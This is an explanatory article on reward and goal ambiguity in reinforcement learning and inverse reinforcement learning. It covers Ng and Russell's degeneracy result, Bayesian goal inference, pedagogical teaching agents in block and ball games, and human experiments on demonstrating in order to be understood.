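# Reward ambiguity when one behaviour satisfies several goals in reinforcement learning

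## How one behaviour can satisfy several goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A designer can write the reward down as a rule, or a teacher can demonstrate the behaviour and let an algorithm infer the rule behind it. With either method, one course of action usually achieves several things at once, and neither rewarding it nor demonstrating it shows which of them the person intended.

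*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) gives an example with three coloured blocks on a table. The green and red blocks are close together, and the blue one is further away. A teacher moves the blue block next to the green one. This also brings blue close to red and groups all three blocks, so the teacher's goal could have been "blue by green", "blue by red" or "all three together".

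The goals that fit a behaviour can also differ in how general they are. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a study of imitation from a handful of examples, includes a questionnaire in which people explain short videos. In the sample video, someone clears a blue box out of the top-right corner and puts a red circle there. The instructions list three possible explanations: move the red circle to the corner, move red objects there, or move circles there. Given a table with a red square and a blue circle, a robot would move nothing under the first explanation, the square under the second, and the circle under the third.

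### States, policies and goals

A state s describes the situation at one moment, here the positions of the blocks and the robot's gripper. An action a is what the agent does next. A trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a) to each step, and training aims to maximize the sum of these numbers. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

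A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, with π(a | s) the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward on average. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input, so the same robot can build a tower on one request and a row on the next. A goal is an outcome to achieve, which can be written as a reward function or as a condition on trajectories, such as "blue ends up close to green".

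Let G(ξ) be the set of goals that a trajectory ξ achieves. For the teacher's move, it has at least three members. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use the term goal ambiguity for cases where the same trajectory can reach two or more goals. Taken literally, this covers almost every trajectory, since setting blue down beside green also achieves "some block has moved" and "the gripper is open". An ambiguity is worth resolving only when two goals in G(ξ) require different behaviour somewhere the agent will act. If green and red are glued together on every table the robot will ever see, it makes no difference which of the three readings the robot adopts, but if the two blocks are half a metre apart, the choice of reading changes what the robot should do.

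Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition generally: ambiguity does no harm if every reward function compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended application. Abbeel and Ng (2004) had already relied on something similar in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

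When several rewards explain the same behaviour, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the task stays the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), explains that two rewards can predict identical behaviour under one set of transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state from a given state and action) and different behaviour under another. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service robot that must do one job across several floor plans, with different limits on its movements and different safety conditions. A designer rarely has a full list of such environments in advance, so outside toy problems it is hard to check whether the ambiguity is harmless.

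### Inference, training and design

The blocks raise three questions that are easily confused. The first is which goal a learner should infer from watching the teacher. The answer depends on assumptions about how teachers behave, and a good answer can still be wrong. The second is which goal a robot pursues after training. Suppose a designer rewards a robot whenever blue ends up in the group, and green and red always start out together. Only an experiment can show which goal the robot pursues once green and red start apart, and the result may not match what a sensible observer would have inferred. (When an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, researchers call it goal misgeneralisation.) The third is what the person could add to the design so that fewer goals fit the behaviour, such as another demonstration, a choice between two trajectories, a sentence of instruction,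 or a training table with the blocks further apart.

Reward ambiguity is different from writing the wrong reward. Russell and Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The designer would reject that behaviour on sight, but the teacher in the block example would have no reason to object, because the demonstrated move is correct and the problem appears only on some other table. The two faults can overlap. If a designer wants the blue block by the green one but writes a reward for putting it by the red one, nobody will notice the mistake as long as the red and green blocks stay glued together.

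Goal ambiguity is a different problem from lack of skill. A robot that drops the block achieves none of the goals, and its failure gives no evidence about which one it was pursuing. If a robot carries the block smoothly to the wrong neighbour, more practice at carrying blocks will not fix the error. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues measure the two separately, scoring how often a learner infers the right goal and how often it can reach a goal.

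### Ng and Russell's observation

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Skalse and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. They found a large set of them and called this problem degeneracy.

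The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction by Jordan Alexander, sets out their theorem. Take a world with finitely many states, and let the vector R list the reward of each state. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 everywhere. That policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities under action 1 and action a, I is the identity matrix, and the inequality must hold in every state. (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the observed policy collects from each starting state. Multiplying it by P₁ − Pₐ compares the expected reward from the states action 1 leads to with that from the states action a leads to. The inequality therefore means that the agent never gains by departing from the observed policy for one step.

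If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero, so the condition holds. This is true for any observed policy, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Any other constant reward satisfies the condition for the same reason, and if some R satisfies it, so does twice R. These solutions are trivial, but they prove that optimality alone can never single out one reward. The set usually contains nontrivial solutions too.

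Ng and Russell chose from the set by rule. They preferred rewards under which the observed action beats the next best one by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. This gives a definite answer that linear programming can find efficiently. But the rule only breaks ties, and nothing in the teacher's behaviour supports the chosen reward over the others in the set. This matters because they valued the reward as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", and transfer to new surroundings is where a wrong choice does harm.

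Collecting more of the same data does not necessarily help. If two rewards produce the same expert behaviour, the data look the same under both, and no estimation method can tell the rewards apart from those data alone, as Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. A body of theorems covers what each kind of data could identify in unlimited amounts. Rawat and Rust still count this ambiguity among the field's foundational challenges, twenty-six years after Ng and Russell's paper, and economists also face it when they estimate people's preferences from their choices over time.

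### Weighted features and noisily rational people

Most of the work since then narrows the problem with two assumptions, one about rewards and one about people.

The assumption about rewards is that they are linear. A feature φᵢ is a measured aspect of behaviour, and a weight wᵢ is the number that fixes how much it counts:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a), or w·φ(s, a) for short.

The discounted sum of the features along a trajectory is a vector Φ(ξ), and the reward of the whole trajectory is w·Φ(ξ). The learner now has to find the d weights in w instead of an arbitrary function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and estimated one set of weights for all the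 drivers. They note that many choices of weights, including all zeroes, still make the demonstrated routes optimal, so linearity does not remove the ambiguity. It also adds a risk, because the learner cannot give weight to a consideration that nobody listed as a feature.

As for people, the assumption is that they are noisily rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this one model covers many kinds of feedback, provided one specifies the options the person was choosing among. For a demonstration the options are all the trajectories the teacher could have produced, so

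P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every available trajectory ξ′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best trajectories. The learner never sees the list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

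In a preference comparison a person sees two trajectories and picks the better one. With only two options the same model becomes the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂ | w) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ₁)) / [exp(β w·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(β w·Φ(ξ₂))].

Dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by the numerator shows that it depends on the trajectories only through the difference Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂). Any feature with the same value on both trajectories cancels, so the person's answer gives no information about its weight. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room with a rug. If both paths end at the destination, a person's choice between them can reveal a dislike of walking on the rug but not the value of arriving. If the person is perfectly reliable, each answer gives the constraint w·(Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0, which cuts the space of possible weights in half.

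Some researchers apply the noise to single actions rather than whole trajectories. Larian and colleagues, for example, model a teacher who at each state chooses an action with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward it can lead to. The two kinds of model can assign different probabilities to the same routes. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes share their first stretch of road. The whole-trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, only because of where the roads fork.

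With either version, a learner can apply Bayes' rule by multiplying its prior belief in each w by the probability of the person's behaviour under that w. In the blocks example, suppose that β is 1 and that the teacher could have carried blue to the red and green pair, carried green to blue, carried red to blue, or left everything alone. "Blue by green" and "blue by red" each give a reward of 1 if the two named blocks end up close together, and "all three together" gives a reward of 1 for every close pair.

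| Teacher's goal | Chance of demonstrating "blue to the pair" | Chance of preferring it to "green to blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue by green | 37% | 50% |
| Blue by red | 37% | 73% |
| All three together | 71% | 88% |

A learner that initially considers the three goals equally likely and watches the teacher carry blue to the pair then assigns 49% probability to "all three together" and 25% to each of the others. The demonstration is stronger evidence for the group goal because a teacher who wanted only one pair could have made another equally good move. Ng and Russell's preference for wide margins would also favour the group goal, whichever goal the teacher had.

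Suppose the true goal was blue by green, and the learner now asks the teacher to choose between "blue to the pair" and "green to blue". Both moves satisfy this teacher equally, so the teacher is equally likely to pick either. The probability of the true goal rises from 25% to 50% if the teacher picks "green to blue", but drops to 17% if the teacher picks "blue to the pair".

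## Drawing balls and stacking blocks: a teacher who avoids ambiguous demonstrations

In the block example above, the learner assumed that a teacher with two equally good moves chooses between them at random. A teacher who wants the learner to understand would choose the move that fits fewer goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues built a computer program that teaches this way and measured how much it helps a learner, which is also a program. The teacher masters every goal before teaching, so clumsy demonstrations do not cause the learner's misreadings.

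### Drawing two balls

The simpler of the two tests is a game called Draw Two Balls, modelled on a psychology experiment with squeaking balls. A bucket holds orange, pink and purple balls, with more purple ones than any other colour. The player draws two balls, one after the other. Drawing orange then orange, or pink then orange, reaches goal 1. Drawing orange then pink reaches goals 1 and 2 together. Any other pair achieves nothing. The player learns what it has achieved from a distinctive sound.

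A learner who sees the teacher draw orange and then pink knows that the teacher reached both goals, but not which one it wanted. The learner estimates this by Bayesian goal inference, which applies Bayes' rule to goals as in the block example. For a demonstration d = (s₁, a₁, …, sₙ, aₙ) by a teacher with policy π,

P(d | g) = π(a₁ | s₁, g) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂, g) · …

The factors P(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ) describe how the world responds to an action. They do not depend on the goal, so they cancel when the learner compares goals. (In both of these tests they equal 1 anyway, because each action has only one possible result.) Bayes' rule then gives

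P(g | d) = P(g) · ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) / Σ P(g′) · ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g′),

where the sum runs over all goals g′. This resembles the action-by-action version of the noisily rational model, but the probabilities come from a trained policy instead of an exponential formula.

Suppose the learner initially considers the two goals equally likely, and a naive teacher of goal 1 uses the three successful draws equally often. This teacher draws (orange, pink) with probability 1/3. A teacher of goal 2 draws (orange, pink) every time, because no other draw achieves that goal.

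| Draw | Naive teacher of goal 1 | Teacher of goal 1 who avoids ambiguity | Teacher of goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange, orange | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pink, orange | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Orange, pink | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the learner sees (orange, pink) from a naive teacher, then

P(goal 1 | orange, pink) = (1/2 · 1/3) / (1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/4.

The first orange ball lowers the probability of goal 1 from 1/2 to 2/5, and the pink ball lowers it to 1/4. A learner who always picks the more probable goal therefore answers "goal 2" and misreads one in three of the naive teacher's demonstrations of goal 1.

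Suppose the teacher of goal 1 always draws (pink, orange), and the learner knows this. A pink first ball then shows that the goal is 1, and (orange, pink) can only mean goal 2. The teacher of goal 2 has not changed its draw and could not have. Its demonstration is clear only because teachers of goal 1 no longer use the same draw. If the learner still believed that teachers of goal 1 choose at random, it would continue to give goal 1 a probability of 1/4 after (orange, pink).

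Demonstrating the same goal several times would also help the learner. A naive teacher of goal 1 has only a 1 in 27 chance of producing the ambiguous draw three times in a row, so a learner who knew that three demonstrations shared a goal would rarely remain unsure which goal it was. But in Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' experiments, the teacher picks a goal separately for each demonstration, so the learner has to interpret each one on its own.

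### How much doubt a shared action leaves

The 1/4 is an instance of a general formula, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, proved for a person and a robot who work together. Suppose that a person who works alone and never makes mistakes has k best actions for one goal and m best actions for another, and chooses among them at random. If the robot sees an action that is best for both goals, the probability of the goal with k best actions becomes

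m·b / (m·b + k·b′),

where b and b′ are the robot's earlier beliefs in the two goals. Treat each draw of two balls as one action. Goal 2 has one successful draw and goal 1 has three, so with equal starting beliefs the formula gives goal 2 a probability of 3/4. The result is always below 1 as long as the robot started with some belief in both goals, however reliable the person is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

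The ceiling can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In one example, a person and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes, and two blocks already stand on top of each other. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. If the robot's initial belief in the low shape was 20%, it rises to only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting a block on top instead would also have led to the tall shape. The same happens whenever the initial belief in the low shape is under a third.

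The solution is the same as with the balls. A person who wants the tall shape and expects the robot to reason this way puts a block on top first, because that move can only mean "tall". A block at the side then means "low". A robot that expects the person to choose this way becomes certain of the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that such reasoning yields the best possible joint strategy if every goal has signalling moves that no other goal shares and using them doesn't reduce the reward. The ball game meets both conditions. However, their demonstration has only two goals, and the person in it is a mathematical model.

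### Training the teacher and the learner

The clear teacher in the table follows a rule written by hand. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues wanted agents to discover such behaviour by reinforcement learning, and their algorithm has two phases.

In the first phase the teacher practises alone. It picks a goal from those it has reached so far, acts, and learns from the resulting trajectory. A naive teacher does only this. Whenever a pedagogical teacher reaches the goal it picked, it also applies Bayesian goal inference to its own trajectory, as a learner watching it would, and gives itself an extra reward if it infers the right goal. Ambiguous successes still earn the ordinary reward but not the extra one, so over time the policy shifts towards trajectories that point to one goal.

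The second phase trains the learner, which starts with no skill. In each round, the teacher picks a goal the learner has achieved at least once and demonstrates it. The learner infers the goal from the demonstration, using its own policy because it cannot see the teacher's. The teacher then tells the learner whether it inferred the right goal. If it did, the learner keeps the demonstration as training data. Either way, the learner then attempts the goal it inferred and learns from the attempt.

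A literal learner stops there, while a pragmatic learner also gives itself a bonus when it reaches the inferred goal and can infer that goal from its own trajectory. The bonus can help it interpret someone else's demonstrations because its own policy supplies the probabilities in the formula. If the learner moves in the same way for two goals, the formula assigns both the same probability and no demonstration can separate them. The bonus encourages it to behave differently for different goals, but does not ensure that it separates them in the same way as the teacher. For that, the learner depends on the demonstrations it has kept.

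Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use "pragmatic" differently. Their pragmatic robot assumes that the person chooses actions to inform it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' pragmatic learner does not assume this about the teacher, and only trains itself to behave in ways that are easier to interpret.

In the ball game, the trained naive teacher of goal 1 alternated between (pink, orange) and (orange, pink), while the pedagogical teacher always drew (pink, orange). The naive teacher could infer its own goal from 82% of its draws, and the pedagogical teacher from all of them. The pedagogical teacher also avoided (orange, orange), although that draw reaches only goal 1. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues explain this by noting that an observer could not recognise the goal after the first ball. But the bonus depends on the completed draw, so it does not directly reward making the goal clear early. The teacher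 may also have learned to avoid drawing orange first because that often led to the ambiguous draw during training.

No learner could tell the goals apart when a naive teacher drew (orange, pink). With a pedagogical teacher, learners inferred every goal correctly and learned faster. The pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner reached full success in half the time the naive teacher and literal learner needed.

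### Thirty-five arrangements of three blocks

The larger test uses two simulated Fetch robots, one as teacher and one as learner, each with an arm and a gripper. Nine yes-or-no facts describe an arrangement of the three coloured blocks. Three are about whether each pair of blocks is close together, and six are about whether each block is above each of the others. Only 35 of the 512 combinations are physically possible, and these are the goals, which include pyramids and stacks of two or three blocks. The ambiguity arises because several arrangements can match the relations that a goal requires.

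A demonstration lasts 100 time steps, and Bayesian goal inference multiplies the probabilities of all its actions, so the method is sensitive to small differences in movement. If each action were 5% more probable under one goal than under another, 100 actions would produce odds of about 130 to 1. A teacher might therefore earn its bonus through small, consistent differences in how it moves the gripper that no outsider would notice. The pedagogical teacher inferred its own goal from 95.6% of its demonstrations and the naive teacher from 83.4%, but these figures alone do not prove that the demonstrations became clearer to anyone else.

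A second measure, the ambiguity score, depends only on outcomes. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues listed six situations by hand, each with a starting arrangement and two goals that are easy to confuse, and created variants by swapping the block colours. The teacher demonstrates both goals from the same start, and the situation counts as ambiguous if the two demonstrations have the same outcome. Over 500 situations sampled from the list, the score was 64% for the naive teacher and 9% for the pedagogical one.

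One comparison used the starting layout of the earlier block example, with the goals "blue close to red" and "all three close together". The naive teacher carried the blue block over for both goals. The pedagogical teacher did so only for the second goal, and for the first it carried the red block over to the blue one. So the pedagogical teacher had learned to produce different outcomes as well as different movements. Every situation on the list was chosen because it was ambiguous, so the 64% does not estimate how often ordinary block tasks are ambiguous.

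Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then trained learners with every combination of teacher and learner. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the learner inferred the right goal from a new demonstration, and the second is how often it reached a goal it was given.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% / 50.2% | 68.9% / 90.6% | 75.3% / 93.3% |
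| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% / 84.8% | 76.3% / 95.5% | 76.0% / 96.6% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% / 62.7% | 78.8% / 91.5% | 80.0% / 94.5% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% / 89.4% | 82.2% / 96.8% | 84.7% / 97.1% |

A learner must both infer the teacher's goal and reach it, so Caselles-Dupré and colleagues multiply the success rates for the two steps. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the product is 0.15 for a naive teacher with a literal learner and 0.62 for a pedagogical teacher with a pragmatic learner. The first pair needs 500 demonstrations per goal to get to 0.62. With 1,000, the products are 0.70 and 0.82, and the second pair's rate of reaching goals is less than four percentage points higher.

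Even the smallest of these amounts, 100 demonstrations for each of 35 goals, adds up to 3,500, far more than most people would have the patience to give. With 10 per goal, the pedagogical and pragmatic pair still did best, but no pair mastered all the goals.

### Why the gain shrinks

With 100 demonstrations per goal, making only the learner pragmatic improves goal inference by 30 percentage points, while making only the teacher pedagogical improves it by 19. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the pedagogical teacher helps more, adding almost five points compared with less than one for the pragmatic learner.

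The learner's errors probably have two causes, a poor policy early in training and ambiguous demonstrations. The learner interprets demonstrations through its own policy, so after little training it misreads even clear ones. It then loses each misread demonstration as training data, which slows its progress further. The 30.9% in the table therefore reflects lack of skill as well as goal ambiguity. More data gradually improves the policy, but only the teacher can remove the ambiguity in single demonstrations. With a naive teacher and a pragmatic learner, goal inference accuracy is 76% after 500 demonstrations per goal and still 76% after 1,000.

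A comparison with another way of inferring goals supports this. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a separate neural network on demonstrations labelled with their goals, to predict the goal directly from a demonstration. The table shows how often each method inferred the right goal from new demonstrations.

| Demonstrations and method | 100 per goal | 500 per goal | 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
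| Naive, separate network | 38.4% | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| Naive, Bayesian inference | 61.3% | 76.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical, separate network | 46.2% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| Pedagogical, Bayesian inference | 69.2% | 82.2% | 84.7% |

Bayesian inference does much better than the network when data are scarce, but its lead is under three points with 1,000 pedagogical demonstrations per goal. With that many demonstrations, the network does 14 points better when they come from the pedagogical teacher than when they come from the naive teacher. The network never uses the learner's policy, so the pedagogical demonstrations must contain information that a quite different method can use.

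In another comparison, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues added a training term that made the learner copy the demonstrated actions. This learner reached 52.5% of goals but inferred only 2.3% correctly, about what random guessing among 35 goals would achieve. They attribute the poor inference to the copying, which altered the action probabilities that the inference depends on. An agent can therefore perform well on the goals even if its policy is not a usable model of the teacher.

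### Conditions that a human teacher would not meet

In these experiments the learner can use its own policy in place of the teacher's because the two agents have the same kind of body and network design and are trained the same way. A person guiding a robot arm would move differently and might not avoid ambiguity in the same places. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people who are demonstrating choose a path that distinguishes their goal from others.

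Teacher and learner also share a complete list of goals. The formula assigns probability only to goals on the list, so if the learner in the red circle example had no entry for "move red objects", no demonstration could lead it to infer that goal. The list must also be finite, since the learner evaluates the formula for every goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues note that a separate prediction network could handle infinitely many goals, but that their own method would not easily extend to that case.

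The teacher also makes the learner's task easier by saying whether each inference is correct. In a game with two goals, a "no" means the other goal is the right one. The algorithm does not use this information, but it discards the demonstration, which keeps misread demonstrations out of the training data. A person who shows a robot something once and then leaves would not provide this feedback. The accuracy figures in the tables do not depend on the feedback, because the tests measure the learner's inference before the teacher answers.

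The pedagogical teacher has no information about the individual learner, a limitation Caselles-Dupré and colleagues left for later work. *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) describes a teacher that first watches a learner in a simple maze and infers its goal and how far it can see. For a harder maze, the teacher then picks the demonstration with the highest expected reward for that learner, minus a penalty that grows with the demonstration's length. Learners did better with this teacher than with one that ignored their differences. But the learner already has a goal, and the demonstration shows it where to find things. It does not have to infer the teacher's goal, so the study does not test whether a model of the learner reduces goal ambiguity.

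*Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in language-guided goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) applies the same approach to ambiguous instructions. *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2023) compares instructions with demonstrations on block stacking. Pedagogy and pragmatism together raised the paper's measure of training efficiency from 28.8 to 35.7 when the teacher only gave demonstrations, and by two or three points when it used instructions, with or without demonstrations.

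A clear demonstration may also take more effort. Carrying the red block to the blue one is no harder than carrying the blue block to the red one, but an arm reaching for one of two neighbouring blocks has to swing wide to show early which one it is going for. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, measured this extra effort for a robot whose movements a human observer has to interpret. If another possible target lies in an oval zone around the robot's path, their system exaggerates the movement. Otherwise, it takes the most efficient path.

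They scored the movements on a scale set by the range of their training data. In ambiguous scenes with two blocks, the robot's separation from the wrong block rose from 0.52 to 0.70 compared with the unmodified system, and its efficiency fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In unambiguous scenes its efficiency rose from 0.65 to 0.80. These scores are calculated from the geometry of the path, and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have not yet tested whether people recognise the target sooner.

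### Learning from successes and failures

A robot may also have to learn from a teacher who makes no effort to be clear. In *Learning from Ambiguous Demonstrations with Self-Explanation Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Zha, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) let the robot learn from its own attempts which aspects of a demonstration matter.

In the paper's main example, a person uses a keyboard to steer a simulated arm that pushes a ring and a block into two square regions. The regions stay at fixed locations, L1 and L2, but their colours, blue and yellow, may swap between attempts. The person wants the ring in the blue region and the block in the yellow one, and pushes them there. If blue is at L1, these pushes also fit the goal "ring to L1, block to L2". The two goals require different pushes once the colours swap.

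An expert gives the robot ten statements that may be true or false, such as "ring at blue" and "ring at L1". A classifier sets pᵢ(s) to 1 if statement i is true in state s and to −1 if it is false. A neural network, the self-explanation network, looks at the state and gives each statement a weight uᵢ for its relevance to success. The weighted sum h(s) = Σ uᵢ·pᵢ(s) then modifies the task reward r for a step from s to s′:

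r̂ = r + h(s′) − h(s).

Over an attempt, the added terms sum to the final value of h minus its initial value, so the robot cannot collect extra reward by pushing the ring back and forth. The robot's policy can also take the weights directly as input.

To train the weights, Zha and colleagues store successful attempts, including the demonstrations, separately from failed ones. They place the self-explanation network inside a larger model that learns to tell the two groups apart. For example, the ring might end up at L1 in one success, when L1 is blue, and in one failure, when L1 is yellow. The weight of "ring at blue" should grow because it is true only in the success, while "ring at L1" is true in both and doesn't help distinguish them.

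With 15 demonstrations of this task, robots with the self-explanation network learned more steadily and reached higher scores sooner than robots using the same learning algorithms without it. Giving the weights to the policy as input was especially useful. The trained networks generally gave more weight to colours than to places. In one exception, a trained robot gave "ring at L1" more weight than "ring at blue" after the block was in the yellow region. Only one region was free by then, so both readings required the same push and the error did no harm.

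The method also improved learning in a version of Pac-Man. In the five demonstrations, the player hurried to eat a power pellet while a ghost happened to be near. This behaviour fits both "eat the pellet at once" and "eat it when a ghost is close", and the second is the better rule because the pellet's effect wears off.

Zha and colleagues ran each algorithm only three times, in simulators that supply the exact positions of all objects. Some of the improvement may have little to do with ambiguity, because the network also helped one of the two learning algorithms in an easier version of the pushing task, where the colours never move and the list contains no statements about places.

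The robot also receives a task reward, which determines which reading is right. In training, the robot gets credit for matching the colours even after they have changed places, and a demonstration with blue at L1 cannot supply that information. If blue had stayed at L1 throughout, "ring at blue" and "ring at L1" would always have been true together, and comparing successes with failures could not have separated them.

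## How people demonstrate when they want to be understood

The clear teacher in the ball and block games was a program trained with a bonus for demonstrations that pointed to one goal. People receive no such training, so a robot can rely on them for clear demonstrations only if they give them without it. *Showing versus Doing* tested whether they do by giving two groups the same tasks and telling only one group that somebody would learn from watching.

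### Paths over coloured tiles

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals, and the instructions identified the right one. The Do group earned money for reaching it. Each person in the Show group had a partner who would see their moves but did not know the goal, and earned money according to how well the partner did. To reach one of the goals, a player could go right and then up, or up and then right. Going right first also leads towards another goal in the lower right corner, so going up first is clearer. For the two goals that offered such a choice, people in the Show group took the clearer path in 1.82 of three attempts on average, against 1.05 in the Do group. Every path ended at its goal, so an observer who watched to the end could have learned the goal from either group, but the Show group revealed it sooner.

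In the second experiment, even a complete path could leave the reward function ambiguous. Another 58 people crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible reward functions, and players lost two points for crossing a dangerous tile. A path over only white tiles loses no points under any of the eight, so it doesn't show whether the player was avoiding the coloured tiles or didn't need to cross them.

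Everyone knew which colours were safe, and everyone earned points for their own route. People in the Show group were also told that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their bonus.

| Average per player | Do group | Show group |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first | 82% | 87% |
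| Return visits to the same position | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People in the Show group walked through several safe colours, stayed on them when white tiles were available, and stepped back and forth where two safe colours met. They earned as many points as the Do group, because a detour over safe tiles lost them no points. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points people would give up to demonstrate more clearly.

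Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether the Show group's paths were more informative by giving the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm recovered the tiles' values more accurately from the Show group's paths, even though it assumes every demonstrator is only doing the task.

They modelled a showing teacher as someone who imagines such an observer and prefers trajectories that lead the observer to the right answer:

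P(ξ | R) ∝ [probability that the observer gives to R after seeing ξ]^α,

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. In the ball game, an observer of a naive teacher gives goal 1 a probability of 1 after (orange, orange) or (pink, orange), and 1/4 after (orange, pink). With α = 1, a showing teacher of goal 1 would produce the ambiguous draw one time in nine, instead of one in three.

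### Planning over what the observer believes

This formula ranks whole trajectories by how informative they are and ignores what they cost the teacher. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put both considerations into one reward. For a step from s to s′, the teacher receives

R(s, a, s′) + κ·[bₜ₊₁(R) − bₜ(R)],

where bₜ(R) is the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function after t steps, and κ says how much the teacher cares about being understood. If κ is 10, a detour that costs two points is worthwhile only if it raises the observer's belief in the truth by more than 20 percentage points.

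The added term has the same form as the one in Zha and colleagues' method, which prevented a robot from collecting reward by pushing a ring back and forth. Here, however, going back and forth can increase the teacher's reward, because the teacher plans over both its position and the observer's belief. When the teacher crosses a tile again, the observer still remembers the earlier crossing, so the second one adds evidence that the tile is safe. Further crossings add little once the observer is nearly certain. The model can therefore produce the loops that people made on the coloured tiles.

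Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted this model to each person's paths. Including the observer's beliefs greatly improved the fit for the Show group but made no significant difference for the Do group.

New participants watched the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. Half of them read that the player knew about the audience and was trying to show the colours. Demonstrations from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.5, which would take an observer from 75% correct to 82%. Reading that the player was trying to teach multiplied the odds by only 1.14, which would take the same observer from 75% to 77%. Yet each raised observers' confidence by between three and four points on a 100-point scale. So believing that somebody is teaching can increase a learner's confidence more than it improves their answers.

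In another experiment in the same paper, people risked losing points to make their demonstrations clear. Players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile, and green "jumper" tiles sometimes carried them over the next tile. Strong jumpers worked 75% of the time and weak ones 25%. People who had to show a partner which kind they had made more jumps, including more that risked landing on red. A risky jump is a good signal if the observer reasons that nobody would try it with weak jumpers. Even a failed jump can be informative, because the attempt shows what the player expected. These demonstrations more than doubled observers' odds of naming the right kind. However, the partner's answer was worth 50 points to the demonstrator, and few everyday teachers have that much at stake.

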